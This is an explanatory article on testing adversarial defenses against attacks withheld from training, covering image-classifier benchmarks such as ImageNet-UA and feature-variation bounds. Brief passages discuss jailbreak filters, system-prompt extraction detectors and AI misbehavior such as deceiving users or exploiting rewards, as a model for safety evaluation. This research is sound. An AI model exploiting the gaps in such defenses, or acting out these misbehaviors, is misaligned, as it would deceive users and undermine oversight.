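# Testing defenses on attack types withheld from training, as a model for testing whether AI safety training generalizes

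## What is an unforeseen attack, and why keep one out of training?

Adversarial robustness is the area of machine learning concerned with inputs that somebody has altered to make a model fail. Most work in the field tests attacks, which are methods for producing such inputs, against defenses, which are usually ways of training a model to resist them. Since about 2019, a smaller group of studies has measured how well defenses work against attacks that their designers kept out of training. These studies began with image classifiers and later moved to language models. Their experimental design may also help AI safety researchers find out whether training a model out of some kinds of bad behavior makes other kinds rarer too.

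### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The change was too small for a person to notice, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the description of the paper's figure in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

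For each pixel value, the method works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then shifts it slightly in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear model. If the model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε*mn*. An image has many inputs, so the output can change a lot even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does little harm because its effects mostly cancel.

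For language models, the corresponding attack is a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation designed to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

### Threat models and adversarial training

Before defending a model, people have to choose a threat model, which is the set of changes to an input that they assume an attacker can make. For images, this set is usually defined by a limit on the size of the change. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, and an L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. Other threat models allow the attacker to warp the image slightly or recolor it.

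The standard defense is adversarial training: training a model on inputs that an attack has altered to make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimization problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For a training image *x* with correct label *y*, an attack algorithm searches the allowed set *S* for the change δ that makes the loss *L* as large as possible. The training step then adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss on that altered image. This adjustment changes the model's weak points, so the algorithm searches again, and the loop repeats until training ends. Mądry and colleagues ran the search with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps toward higher loss and returns to the allowed set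 whenever a step leaves it.

Adversarial training works against the attack used in training. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used one large step instead of many small ones, cut a network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that a one-step attack reduced an ordinary digit classifier to 6.4% accuracy, while their adversarially trained classifier kept 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. Adversarial training worked less well on small color photographs, where accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures but 45.8% under attack.

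If the loss in the formula is small for every change in *S*, no attack in *S* succeeds, but attacks outside *S* might still succeed. Mądry and colleagues found that the digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply once changes were slightly larger than the limit used in training. Robustness can extend beyond *S*, though. The same classifier held up well against fairly large L2-limited changes, although it was trained only on L∞-limited ones.

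Robustness can also fail against attacks that stay well within the threat model used in training. Networks trained on the one-step attack at large perturbation sizes overfitted to the narrow set of images it produces, and had no robustness against the many-step attack, which obeyed the same size limit. Training on one attack covers only part of what a threat model allows the attacker to do.

### Why the score on the trained attack says little

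*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) points out that hardening a model against one threat model assumes that the attacker will stay within it. Attackers have no reason to do so. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. A taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes another case, in which researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimization. Cropping or masking a logo changes some pixels far more than a typical L∞ limit allows, so a detector hardened only against changes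 within that limit would have had no guarantee against it.

A model trained against one type of attack can fail almost completely when the attacker can use others. Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers on a 100-class set of photographs against an attacker who could choose, for each picture, any of five attacks: L∞, L2, warping, recoloring and changes to the image's compressed JPEG form. A model adversarially trained on L∞ attacks got 0.5% of pictures right, and one trained on L2 attacks got 12.3%. The test is severe because a picture counts as correct only if the model withstands all five attacks, but a real attacker would also use whichever attack worked.

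A model that is more robust to one attack can be less robust to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows this in a small task borrowed from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each very slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands an attacker who can change every feature a little, but fails against one who can change a single feature a lot. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands the second attacker but fails against the first, because a small change to each weak feature is enough to cancel the correlation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, at the attack sizes they chose, no classifier can average below 50% error across the two attacks, and always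 giving the same answer already achieves 50%.

That is a toy example, and they caution that distributions this simple may not show what is inevitable on real data. On digits and small photographs, they found a milder conflict. Models trained on several attacks together usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained on just one. So the proof doesn't show that hardening a model against one attack will always weaken it against another, but it does show that a score on one attack can't be treated as a measure of general robustness.

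### Source, target and the gap between them

Researchers used the phrase "unforeseen attack" for some years without a formal definition. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, supplied one. They treat a threat model as a function *N* that gives, for each input *x*, the set *N(x)* of inputs the attacker can turn it into, with *x* itself always included. The adversarial risk of a model *f* under that threat model is its average loss when the attacker makes the worst available choice every time:

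$$L_N(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here the average is over the whole population of inputs, which nobody can observe. A developer can instead compute the same average over the examples in hand, written $\hat{L}_N(f)$.

The defender trains on a source threat model *S*, and the attacker uses a target threat model *T*. If *S* contains everything in *T*, the attack is foreseen, and the risk under *T* cannot exceed the risk under *S*. If *T* strictly contains *S*, meaning that the attacker can do everything the defender planned for and more, the attack is unforeseen. The risk under *T* is then at least as high as under *S*, but the definition does not determine how much higher.

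The generalization gap is the risk the deployed model will face minus the risk the defender measured in training. Dai and colleagues split it into two parts. The threat-model part, $L_T(f)-L_S(f)$, is the true risk under the target minus the true risk under the source. The sample part, $L_S(f)-\hat{L}_S(f)$, is the true risk under the source minus the risk measured on the training examples. The two parts add up to the whole gap because the true risk under the source cancels.

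The sample part is the familiar problem of learning from limited data. A model may resist an attack on its training pictures and do worse against the same attack on new pictures, and more training pictures should help. The threat-model part is the price of the attacker's extra options. More pictures attacked in the old way offer no assurance about it. (Dai and colleagues also derive an upper bound on this part, based on how far a model's internal features move under attack.)

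One of their results shows why it is worth keeping the two apart. They adversarially trained a classifier of small photographs on L2 attacks. It scored 88.49% on unaltered pictures and 66.65% under the source attack. Accuracy was 66.52% when the attacker could choose between the source attack and recoloring, and 0.76% when the attacker could choose between the source attack and warping. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the threat-model part is about a tenth of a percentage point for recoloring and about 66 points for warping, and neither could have been predicted from the 66.65% alone.

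Most experimenters use "unforeseen" more loosely than this. For Kang and colleagues, an unforeseen attack is one that the defense's designer does not know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged. Others mean any attack not used in training, even if it is weaker than the attacks that were. Under the strict definition, a model can never do better on the target than on the source, but under the loose one it can if the new attack is weak, so a high score may be due more to the attack's weakness than to the defense. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a defense on a very broad threat model, and it did well on several narrower attacks not used in training. Dai and colleagues point out that the broad threat model already contained a large portion of the narrower ones, so much of that success is close to the foreseen case.

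"Withheld attack" is a safer term for an unforeseen attack in the loose sense, meaning one kept out of a defense's training and tuning and used only to test it. Any withheld attack can also be used in a strict test, where the attacker chooses for each input between the withheld attack and the one used in training, as Dai and colleagues did with warping. The defense's score on this test can't be higher than its score on the withheld attack alone.

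### Three levels of novelty

How new a withheld attack is depends on which attacks the defense was trained on. The mildest test uses new examples of a known attack, such as the same pixel changes, under the same size limit, applied to new pictures. A harder test uses a new variant from a known family (a group of attacks that work by the same method), such as pixel changes with a higher size limit. The hardest test uses a new family, such as warping the picture when the model was trained only on pixel changes.

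Jailbreak research has the same levels, though not always under those names. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from six jailbreak strategies and tested each defense on new examples of every strategy and on an altered variant of it. For example, one strategy puts the request in code, and its variant uses a different code. The best defense was an input filter trained on one observed example of each strategy plus about a thousand machine-written imitations. It cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the attacker what he wants, by a factor of more than 240 on new examples and more than 15 on variants. Both are large improvements, but the filter was much less effective one level up. Peng and colleagues call the variants "out-of-distribution", which a reader could easily take to mean new families, although the filter had seen an example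 from all six families.

Testing a defense on a new family of attacks requires keeping the whole family out of training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test that withheld every example of one jailbreak type at a time. The more distinct a type's strategy was, the less likely the classifier was to catch it. This result is somewhat hard to interpret, for two reasons. Roleplay as a character was the most common type, so withholding it also left the least data to train on. Three of the other types belonged to a single group, so each still had close relatives in training when it was withheld. Whether such a test reaches the third level or only the second depends on how the researcher defines a family.

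*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a much better result for a detector of prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. With each of four attack families withheld in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average and raised no false alarms. All four families have the same narrow goal, so they may have more in common than jailbreak families usually do. The study also kept the withheld family out of the validation data, a precaution that is easy to neglect. If a developer chooses a detector's settings based on how well it catches the withheld attack, that attack has influenced the defense and no longer counts as unseen.

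Developers who train language models to behave well are in a similar position to the defender with a source threat model. They can train against the misbehavior categories they have thought of and know how to produce on demand, such as deceiving users, exploiting a flawed reward or sabotaging a task. Misbehavior they have not thought of resembles a withheld family. They hope for transfer, which is an improvement on something not trained on that is caused by training on something else. Like robustness researchers testing their defenses, they should therefore ask whether training a model against some misbehavior categories makes it misbehave less in the others.

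## What did the first large benchmark of withheld attacks measure and find?

In 2019, Daniel Kang, Yi Sun, Dan Hendrycks, Tom Brown and Jacob Steinhardt built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that scores image classifiers on attacks left out of their training. They based it on a smaller study they had published earlier that year.

### A grid of 32 attacks

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured how much robustness against one type of attack carries over to other types. Earlier researchers had tried a single size of each attack on low-resolution pictures. Kang and colleagues used full-resolution photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. They tested five types of attack: L∞, L2, L1 (which caps the sum of all the pixel changes), elastic (which warps the picture) and JPEG (which changes the picture's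 compressed form). Each type came in six or seven sizes, for 32 attacks in all.

The researchers trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, against each type of attack at a range of attack sizes, then ran all 32 attacks against every trained copy. This produced a grid of accuracies, with one row per training setup and one column per attack.

Elastic training most clearly failed to transfer to other attacks. Training on warps of size 4 or larger generally made the classifier more accurate against large warps but less accurate against all the other attacks.

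Training on larger elastic warps lowered accuracy against the other four attack types across the sizes in the grid, so choosing different sizes would not have turned the loss into a gain. Comparisons between attack types are usually harder to interpret because the types don't share a scale. A warp of size 4 and a pixel change of size 4 are not equally strong in any meaningful sense, so a defense may do badly against a new attack simply because the experimenter picked a strong version of it.

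Kang and colleagues also showed that a poor choice of attack sizes can easily mislead. They deliberately reduced their grid, dropping the small sizes of the L1, JPEG and elastic (warping) attacks and the large sizes of the L∞ and L2 attacks. In the reduced grid, L1 looked like a stronger attack than L∞, L2 or JPEG, and training on other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against warping. Neither result held in the full grid. Training on other attacks does protect against weak warps, which the reduced grid left out.

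L2 training worked slightly better than L∞ training. Across most of the range of sizes, L2-trained models were a little less accurate against L∞ attacks but more accurate against everything else. This was awkward for the field because most researchers trained and tested on L∞.

### Six attacks for testing only

For the benchmark, Kang and colleagues assumed that a defender might already know about L∞ and L2 attacks, and they set other attacks aside for testing. When OpenAI announced the method in August 2019, Kang and colleagues suggested four test attacks as a starting point. A later version of the paper uses six. L1, Elastic and JPEG come from the first study, and the other three are:

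- Fog, which covers parts of the picture with artificial fog.
- Snow, which places snowflakes at random and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor, which overlays a striped, textured noise pattern.

Each attack uses full access to the classifier's internals to search for its most damaging settings. Random snowfall barely affected a classifier, but optimized snow caused confident mistakes even though its flakes were fainter.

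Kang and colleagues ask people who report a score on ImageNet-UA not to train on these six attacks, though they encourage training on any others. Compliance depends only on good faith, since the code for all six is public.

The researchers trained 48 models on eight attacks: the six test attacks plus L∞ and L2. They tested how well the models trained on L∞ or L2 withstood the six attacks withheld from their training. For comparison, they used the models trained on the test attacks to measure how well a defense can do when it has been trained on the attack it faces.

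During training, the attack picked a random wrong class for each picture and pushed the classifier toward it. The attack's size was also random, between zero and a maximum. Testing used the same kind of attack with many more steps, 200 instead of 10 for most types, so that a model couldn't pass just because the search had stopped early. Causing any wrong answer is easier than causing a particular one, so the reported accuracies are probably somewhat higher than they would be against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.

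### Putting different attacks on one scale

Raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparing attacks. A classifier that gets 40% of pictures right under both fog and warping may have done badly against a weak attack and well against a strong one. Kang and colleagues therefore measured the strength of each attack by its Adversarial Training Accuracy, or ATA. For an attack *A* at size ε, the ATA is the highest accuracy that adversarial training against *A* achieves under that attack. The size used in training can differ from ε, because training on a larger or smaller version sometimes works better.

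They also used ATA to choose the attack sizes. The smallest allowed size is the largest one at which a model trained against the attack still scores within 3 percentage points of 87%, an ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The largest allowed size is the first one that either lowers the trained model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. Between these limits, they doubled the size repeatedly, measured the ATA each time, and kept the six sizes whose ATA values came closest to those of the L∞ attack.

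For Gabor noise, this meant choosing six sizes from ten candidates between 6.25 and 3,200. The ATA values of the chosen six were 84.0, 79.8, 79.8, 66.2, 44.7 and 14.6, close to the L∞ values of 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9. The procedure worked less well for fog. At the largest fog size, a model trained on fog still got 64.7% of pictures right, so the benchmark has no fog attack as severe as its strongest pixel attacks.

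With the sizes fixed, the score of a model *M* against one attack is its Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes, and the denominator is the sum of the best accuracies reached by training against that attack. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained against that attack. The mean UAR, or mUAR, is the average over the six test attacks.

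For the L∞ attack, the six ATA values add up to 362.8. A classifier with ordinary training has a UAR of 7.3 against this attack, so its six accuracies must add up to 7.3% of 362.8, or about 26.5 points. That is an average of 4.4% per size, compared with 60.5% for the reference. No single accuracy can exceed the total, so the ordinary classifier gets at most 26.5% of pictures right at the smallest size, compared with 86.7% of unaltered pictures, even though the attack at that size changes each color value by at most 1 step out of 255.

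The formula gives most of its weight to weak attacks because the reference accuracies are high for them. A model that matched the reference at the four smaller L∞ sizes but got every picture wrong at the two largest would have a UAR of 85.4 (100 × 309.8 / 362.8), so a score in the eighties doesn't show that a defense can withstand strong attacks. A score of 100 is hard to reach even for a model trained on the test attack, because the reference can take the best accuracy at each size from a different model.

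Kang and colleagues published the ATA values with their code, so anyone with a new defense can calculate its UAR for one attack with six test runs and no adversarial training. The drawback is that these values are based on ResNet-50, and Kang and colleagues recommend using them even for classifiers with a different design.

### Half of the possible gain

The table gives results for the main models trained on L∞ attacks, L2 attacks or both. The L∞ and L2 columns show UAR scores against those attacks. The mUAR column covers only the six withheld attacks.

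| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | L∞ score | L2 score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
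| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, size 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| L∞ size 16 and L2 size 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

The best L2-trained model raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7, a gain of 36.7 points, without seeing any of the six attacks. The best score for every attack was above 80, and often above 90. If 90 is a fair ceiling, L2 training achieved 48% of the possible 76-point gain. The share is 56% with a ceiling of 80 and 43% with a ceiling of 100. L2 training therefore achieved roughly half the gain that training on the test attacks themselves would have produced.

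Kang and colleagues found that defenses transferred partially to withheld attacks, so their abstract is too harsh in saying that current defenses "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks". Still, a defense that recovers half of the possible gain is far from adequate.

L2 training helped even against attacks that look nothing like small pixel changes. L1, which limits pixel changes much as L2 does, can't account for the whole rise in the average. The L2-trained model's six scores average 50.7, so they add up to 304.2. Even if it had scored a perfect 100 against L1, its other five scores would average about 41. The ordinary model's six scores add up to only 84, so the same five can't average more than 16.8. Kang and colleagues report substantial improvements against warping, snow and Gabor noise, but fog was an exception, so "half" describes the average and not every attack in it.

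### A rising score on the trained attack

The benchmark's most important warning is that a rising L∞ score can make a model look safer while it loses robustness against most of what the benchmark tests. In the L∞ rows of the table, stronger training improved both the L∞ score and mUAR up to size 4. Between size 4 and size 32, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

Scores also fell against attacks similar to the trained one. The score against L2 dropped from 73.6 to 41.9 over the same range. In the 2019 announcement, Kang and colleagues gave an example with L1. Hardening a model against L∞ attacks at first improved its robustness to both L∞ and L1, but further hardening reduced its robustness to L1 and left its robustness to L∞ about the same.

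A model's score on the attack used in training is a bad guide to choosing the training size. A developer who picked the size with the highest L∞ score would train at size 16 and get an mUAR of 37.5. A developer who could see mUAR would stop at size 4 and get 42.3, along with 9.4 points more accuracy on unaltered pictures. The model trained at size 32 is worse than the one trained at size 16. Its mUAR is barely higher than that of the model trained at size 1, and it misclassifies about twice as many unaltered pictures as that model.

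This general loss of accuracy could explain some of the fall in mUAR, but not all of it. A classifier that makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures will also make more under attack, but between sizes 4 and 32, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about 16% in relative terms, while mUAR fell by about 25%. The model trained on L2 attacks at size 4,800 had even lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, at 68.3%, and still had an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy L∞ training fits the model to L∞ attacks and weakens it against others.

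Repeating part of the experiment with different random starting points changed the results only slightly, as did cutting the number of attack steps from 200 to 50.

### Training on two attacks, or on none

Kang and colleagues also tried training on two attacks at once. They attacked each training picture both ways and updated the model on whichever version produced the larger loss. Joint training on L∞ and L2 attacks took twice as much computation as L2 training and reached an mUAR of 50.9, compared with 50.7 for L2 alone.

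Other pairs did worse, with the second attack weakening the model against the first. A model trained only on L1 attacks at size 306,000 scored 87 against L1, but one trained on both L1 and L∞ scored 62. A model trained only on warps of size 8 scored 91 against warping, but adding L∞ attacks of size 16 cut this to 43. All three pairs included L∞, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on a large and varied collection of attacks.

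Some methods helped without using adversarial examples at all. AugMix applies random simple edits to each training picture and blends the results. It raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and left the model slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures, whereas adversarial training always cost some accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to only 19.0. (These models had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those in the table.)

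AugMix's 10 points are well short of the 36.7 from L2 training and were unevenly spread. The score rose from 24.9 to 38.8 against warping and from 11.9 to 24.7 against snow, but stayed at 1.8 against the JPEG attack. Separate scores are worth publishing because an average over withheld attacks can rise considerably while one of them remains as effective as before.

### The enlarged edition

In 2023 Maximilian Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues released a rewritten and much larger edition of the paper, with Kaufmann as the new first author. They expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and moved from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000. The test uses eight core attacks. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor remain from the earlier six. The four new ones are Wood, which overlays a pattern of rings; Glitch, which shifts color channels within horizontal bars; Kaleidoscope, which adds colored polygons; and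 Pixel, which makes the picture blocky. The new edition drops L1 and moves Fog to the eleven extra attacks.

Developers can use those eleven to adjust a defense's settings. The earlier benchmark had no separate set for this purpose.

The metric also changed, to UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), which is the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight core attacks. It is calculated separately for low, medium and high attack strength, and the main results use medium. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, limiting the benchmark to eight attacks and three strengths was a way to keep testing on ImageNet efficient. UA2 is easier to understand than mUAR, but it drops the comparison with models trained on each attack, so readers can't tell from a UA2 of 14 alone whether the result is poor or close to the best achievable.

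The new edition uses a different baseline, human performance. Paid raters chose the right label for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones, so the attacks mostly leave the content recognizable. People did worst on the Glitch attack, with 80.2% accuracy, and no classifier came close to these figures.

The advantage of L2 training persisted. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 1.6, the best L∞-trained one had 10.0, and the best L2-trained one had 13.9. The results behind the 13.9 were very uneven. L2 training raised accuracy from 0 to 39.7% under the JPEG attack, from 0.1% to 15.4% under Snow, and from 0 to 0.3% under Kaleidoscope. The same defense would have looked like a success or a complete failure depending on which of these attacks a researcher had withheld.

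The new experiments did not reproduce the fall in robustness under heavy L∞ training, but they were unlikely to, because they trained only up to a perturbation size of 8. UA2 rose from 7.9 to 10.0 as the size increased from 4 to 8. In the earlier benchmark, mUAR was flat between those two sizes and fell clearly only at 16 and 32.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues also ran the attacks with random settings instead of optimized ones, and the ranking reversed. Under random distortions, the ordinary ResNet-50 got 55.2% of pictures right and the L2-trained one 43.2%. A test built from random examples of a new distortion would have ranked the undefended model higher, even though its accuracy drops sharply once an attacker chooses the worst case.

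Several of the highest scores came from newer, larger models that had no adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large had a UA2 of 19.2 even though it classified no images correctly under a standard L∞ attack. DINOv2, a large model trained on a huge set of unlabeled images, had the top score, 27.7. Its accuracy was 15.3% under the standard L∞ attack but fell to 0 under AutoAttack, a stronger set of L∞ attacks, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks use the same search method as the standard L∞ attack, which overstated DINOv2's accuracy, so its UA2 may be too high as well.

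The new edition's results for training on several attacks are more encouraging than the old one's. On small photographs, a method that learns what noise to train on, to cover several pixel limits at once, had a UA2 of 51.1. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues compare this with 39.8 for L∞ training, but another of their models, trained on L2 attacks, reached 45.8 on the same pictures, which reduces the advantage to about 5 points. Ordinary L∞ training did just as well, at 51.5, with a thousand times as many pictures, generated by another model. Combining L∞ training with PixMix, which randomly alters training pictures, raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1.

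Despite these methods, most adversarial training still covers one type of attack or a small set, according to *Generalizing Robustness from $\ell_p$ to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, a 2025 workshop paper. *Position* notes that researchers have little theory for predicting which other attacks a given defense will resist. A developer could not have worked out in advance, for example, that L2 training would help so much against JPEG attacks and so little against Kaleidoscope.

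## When does robustness carry over to an attack the model was not trained on?

Dai and colleagues partly answer this question by deriving an upper limit on the extra risk when an attacker has options beyond those covered in training. The limit is loose, but it led them to a training method that improves robustness to several withheld attacks. Other experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that robustness carries over mostly when training has already covered changes close to the ones the new attack makes.

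### A limit on the extra risk

Dai and colleagues split a classifier *f* into two parts. A feature extractor *h* turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a final classifier *g* turns the features into an answer. They then define the variation of the features under a threat model *N*:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\Big]$$

The variation is the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same picture, averaged over all pictures.

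The limit also uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can move for each unit that its input moves. If ρ is the constant for the loss and σ is the constant for the final classifier, then for a source threat model *S* and a wider target threat model *T*:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The proof takes five steps:

1. Take one picture. Let *x*₁ be the most damaging version the target attacker can make, and *x*₂ the most damaging version the source attacker can make. The extra loss is the loss on *x*₁ minus the loss on *x*₂.
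2. Both versions have the same correct label, so their losses differ by at most ρ times the distance between the model's outputs on them.
3. Those outputs differ by at most σ times the distance between the features of *x*₁ and *x*₂.
4. The target attacker can do everything the source attacker can, so both versions belong to the target set. Their features can't be further apart than the furthest pair in that set.
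5. Averaging that furthest distance over all pictures gives the variation under *T*.

A new attack *T* can't do much damage to a model whose features barely change under it. But the defender can't calculate how much the features will change without knowing what *T* is.

### From the known attack to the unknown one

To get around this, Dai and colleagues use an expansion function, written *s*, which converts variation under the source attack into a ceiling on variation under the target attack:

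$$V(h,T)\ \le\ s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

The inequality must hold for every feature extractor that training could produce. The function *s* must increase with source variation and approach zero as source variation does. If such a function exists, the extra risk is at most ρσ·*s*(*V*(*h*,*S*)). Reducing variation under the known attack then lowers this bound, even if the defender doesn't know *s*.

Sometimes no such function exists. Suppose the source attack can alter only the top half of a picture and the target attack can alter all of it. A feature extractor that ignores the top half has zero source variation, but its features may still change a lot when the attacker alters the bottom half. No function that is zero at zero can bound that change. Training the model to keep its features steady under the source attack would then give no guarantee against the target attack.

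Even when an expansion function exists, it can be too steep to help. Dai and colleagues proved that a straight-line expansion function links any two attacks of the L1, L2 and L∞ kind for linear feature extractors that don't stretch some directions far more than others. They could not prove the same for neural networks, so they measured the relationship instead. They saved 315 versions of a network during training on small color photographs, recorded the source and target variation of each, and drew the lowest straight line through the origin that lay above all the points. They then used the line's slope to predict the loss under each target attack.

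The table gives these predictions for two models trained on L2 attacks of size 0.5. The first had ordinary adversarial training, with a source variation of 0.78 and a loss of 0.64 under the source attack. The second had training that also penalized variation, which reduced its source variation to 0.20, and its loss under the source attack was 0.85.

| Target attack | Predicted loss, variation 0.78 | Measured loss | Predicted loss, variation 0.20 | Measured loss |
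|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, size 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| Warping | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |
| L∞, size 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |

Each unit of source variation added about 1.6 to the predicted loss for the larger L2 attack, about 20 for warping and about 23 for L∞. With ten classes of photographs, a model that gave every class the same probability would have a loss of 2.30. All four predictions for warping and L∞ are higher, so they can't rule out that the model does worse than guessing.

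Only the predictions for the larger L2 attack are low enough to be useful, and the measured losses exceeded both of them, so these predictions are estimates rather than guaranteed upper limits. Dai and colleagues say that the bound can be quite loose and may predict losses on new attacks poorly. The predictions were still correct about which model would have the lower loss. The model with less source variation had a lower loss under all three target attacks, including 2.10 compared with 12.26 under warping.

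### Training for steadier features

The penalty used for the second model is called variation regularization. For each training picture, Dai and colleagues add a term to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\ +\ \lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For the second, a search starts from two randomly altered copies of the picture and pushes their features as far apart as the source attack allows. Training then pulls the features back together. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to getting the answer right. Neither term uses the withheld attacks.

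The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a standard network on small photographs. Each score for a withheld attack comes from the strict test, where the attacker can also use the trained attack. In the last column, the attacker can choose any of the attacks, including recoloring.

| Trained attack | λ | Unaltered | Trained attack | Larger L2 | Larger L∞ | Warping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
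| L2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 40.7 | 13.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 33.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The L2-trained model's accuracy rose almost 34 points under warping and fell about 3 points on unaltered pictures. Dai and colleagues saw the gain again when they repeated the training from three random starting points. With lower values of λ, both the gain and the loss were smaller. At 0.25, accuracy under warping was 10.8%, and the model lost only 1 point on unaltered pictures.

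Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell much more with L∞ training, by about 10 points. That model gained about 14 points against warping but did no better against the larger L2 attack. On a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, the penalty lowered an L2-trained model's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 9 points, while its score against all the attacks together rose only from 0.4% to 3.1%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty forces the boundary between classes to be smooth, which may stop the model from fitting some pictures well. Training can also take three times as much computation, although a version with a single search step used less and kept most of the benefit for L2.

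The improvement also depends on which attack the defender trains on. Penalizing variation under L2 attacks helped a great deal against warping, but penalizing variation under warping raised accuracy against L2 attacks only from 5.6% to 10.0%. When the defender trained on warping, the measured relationship between variation under warping and variation under the unseen attack was steepest near zero, and a straight line fit it poorly.

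Training on the target attacks still works better if the defender knows what they are. Dai and colleagues trained the same standard network on all four test attacks, using the most damaging one for each picture. It got 27.2% of pictures right against all four together, while the best model with variation regularization, which had trained on one attack, got 11.3%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures again fell, to 77.8%.

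### Attacks that exclude each other

In Tramèr and Boneh's toy task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, robustness to one attack rules out robustness to another. Each weak feature is random noise centered on η*y*, where *y* is the label, +1 or −1, and η is a small number. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature. An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η can't flip the strong feature, but can move the center of every weak feature from η*y* to −η*y*.

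When the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input labeled +1, the strong feature points to −1 while the weak ones still point to +1. The L∞ attacker can produce the same pattern by shifting the weak features of an input labeled −1. The two kinds of altered input follow exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same is true with the labels swapped, so the average error across the two attacks can't fall below 50%, even with more training data or a larger model.

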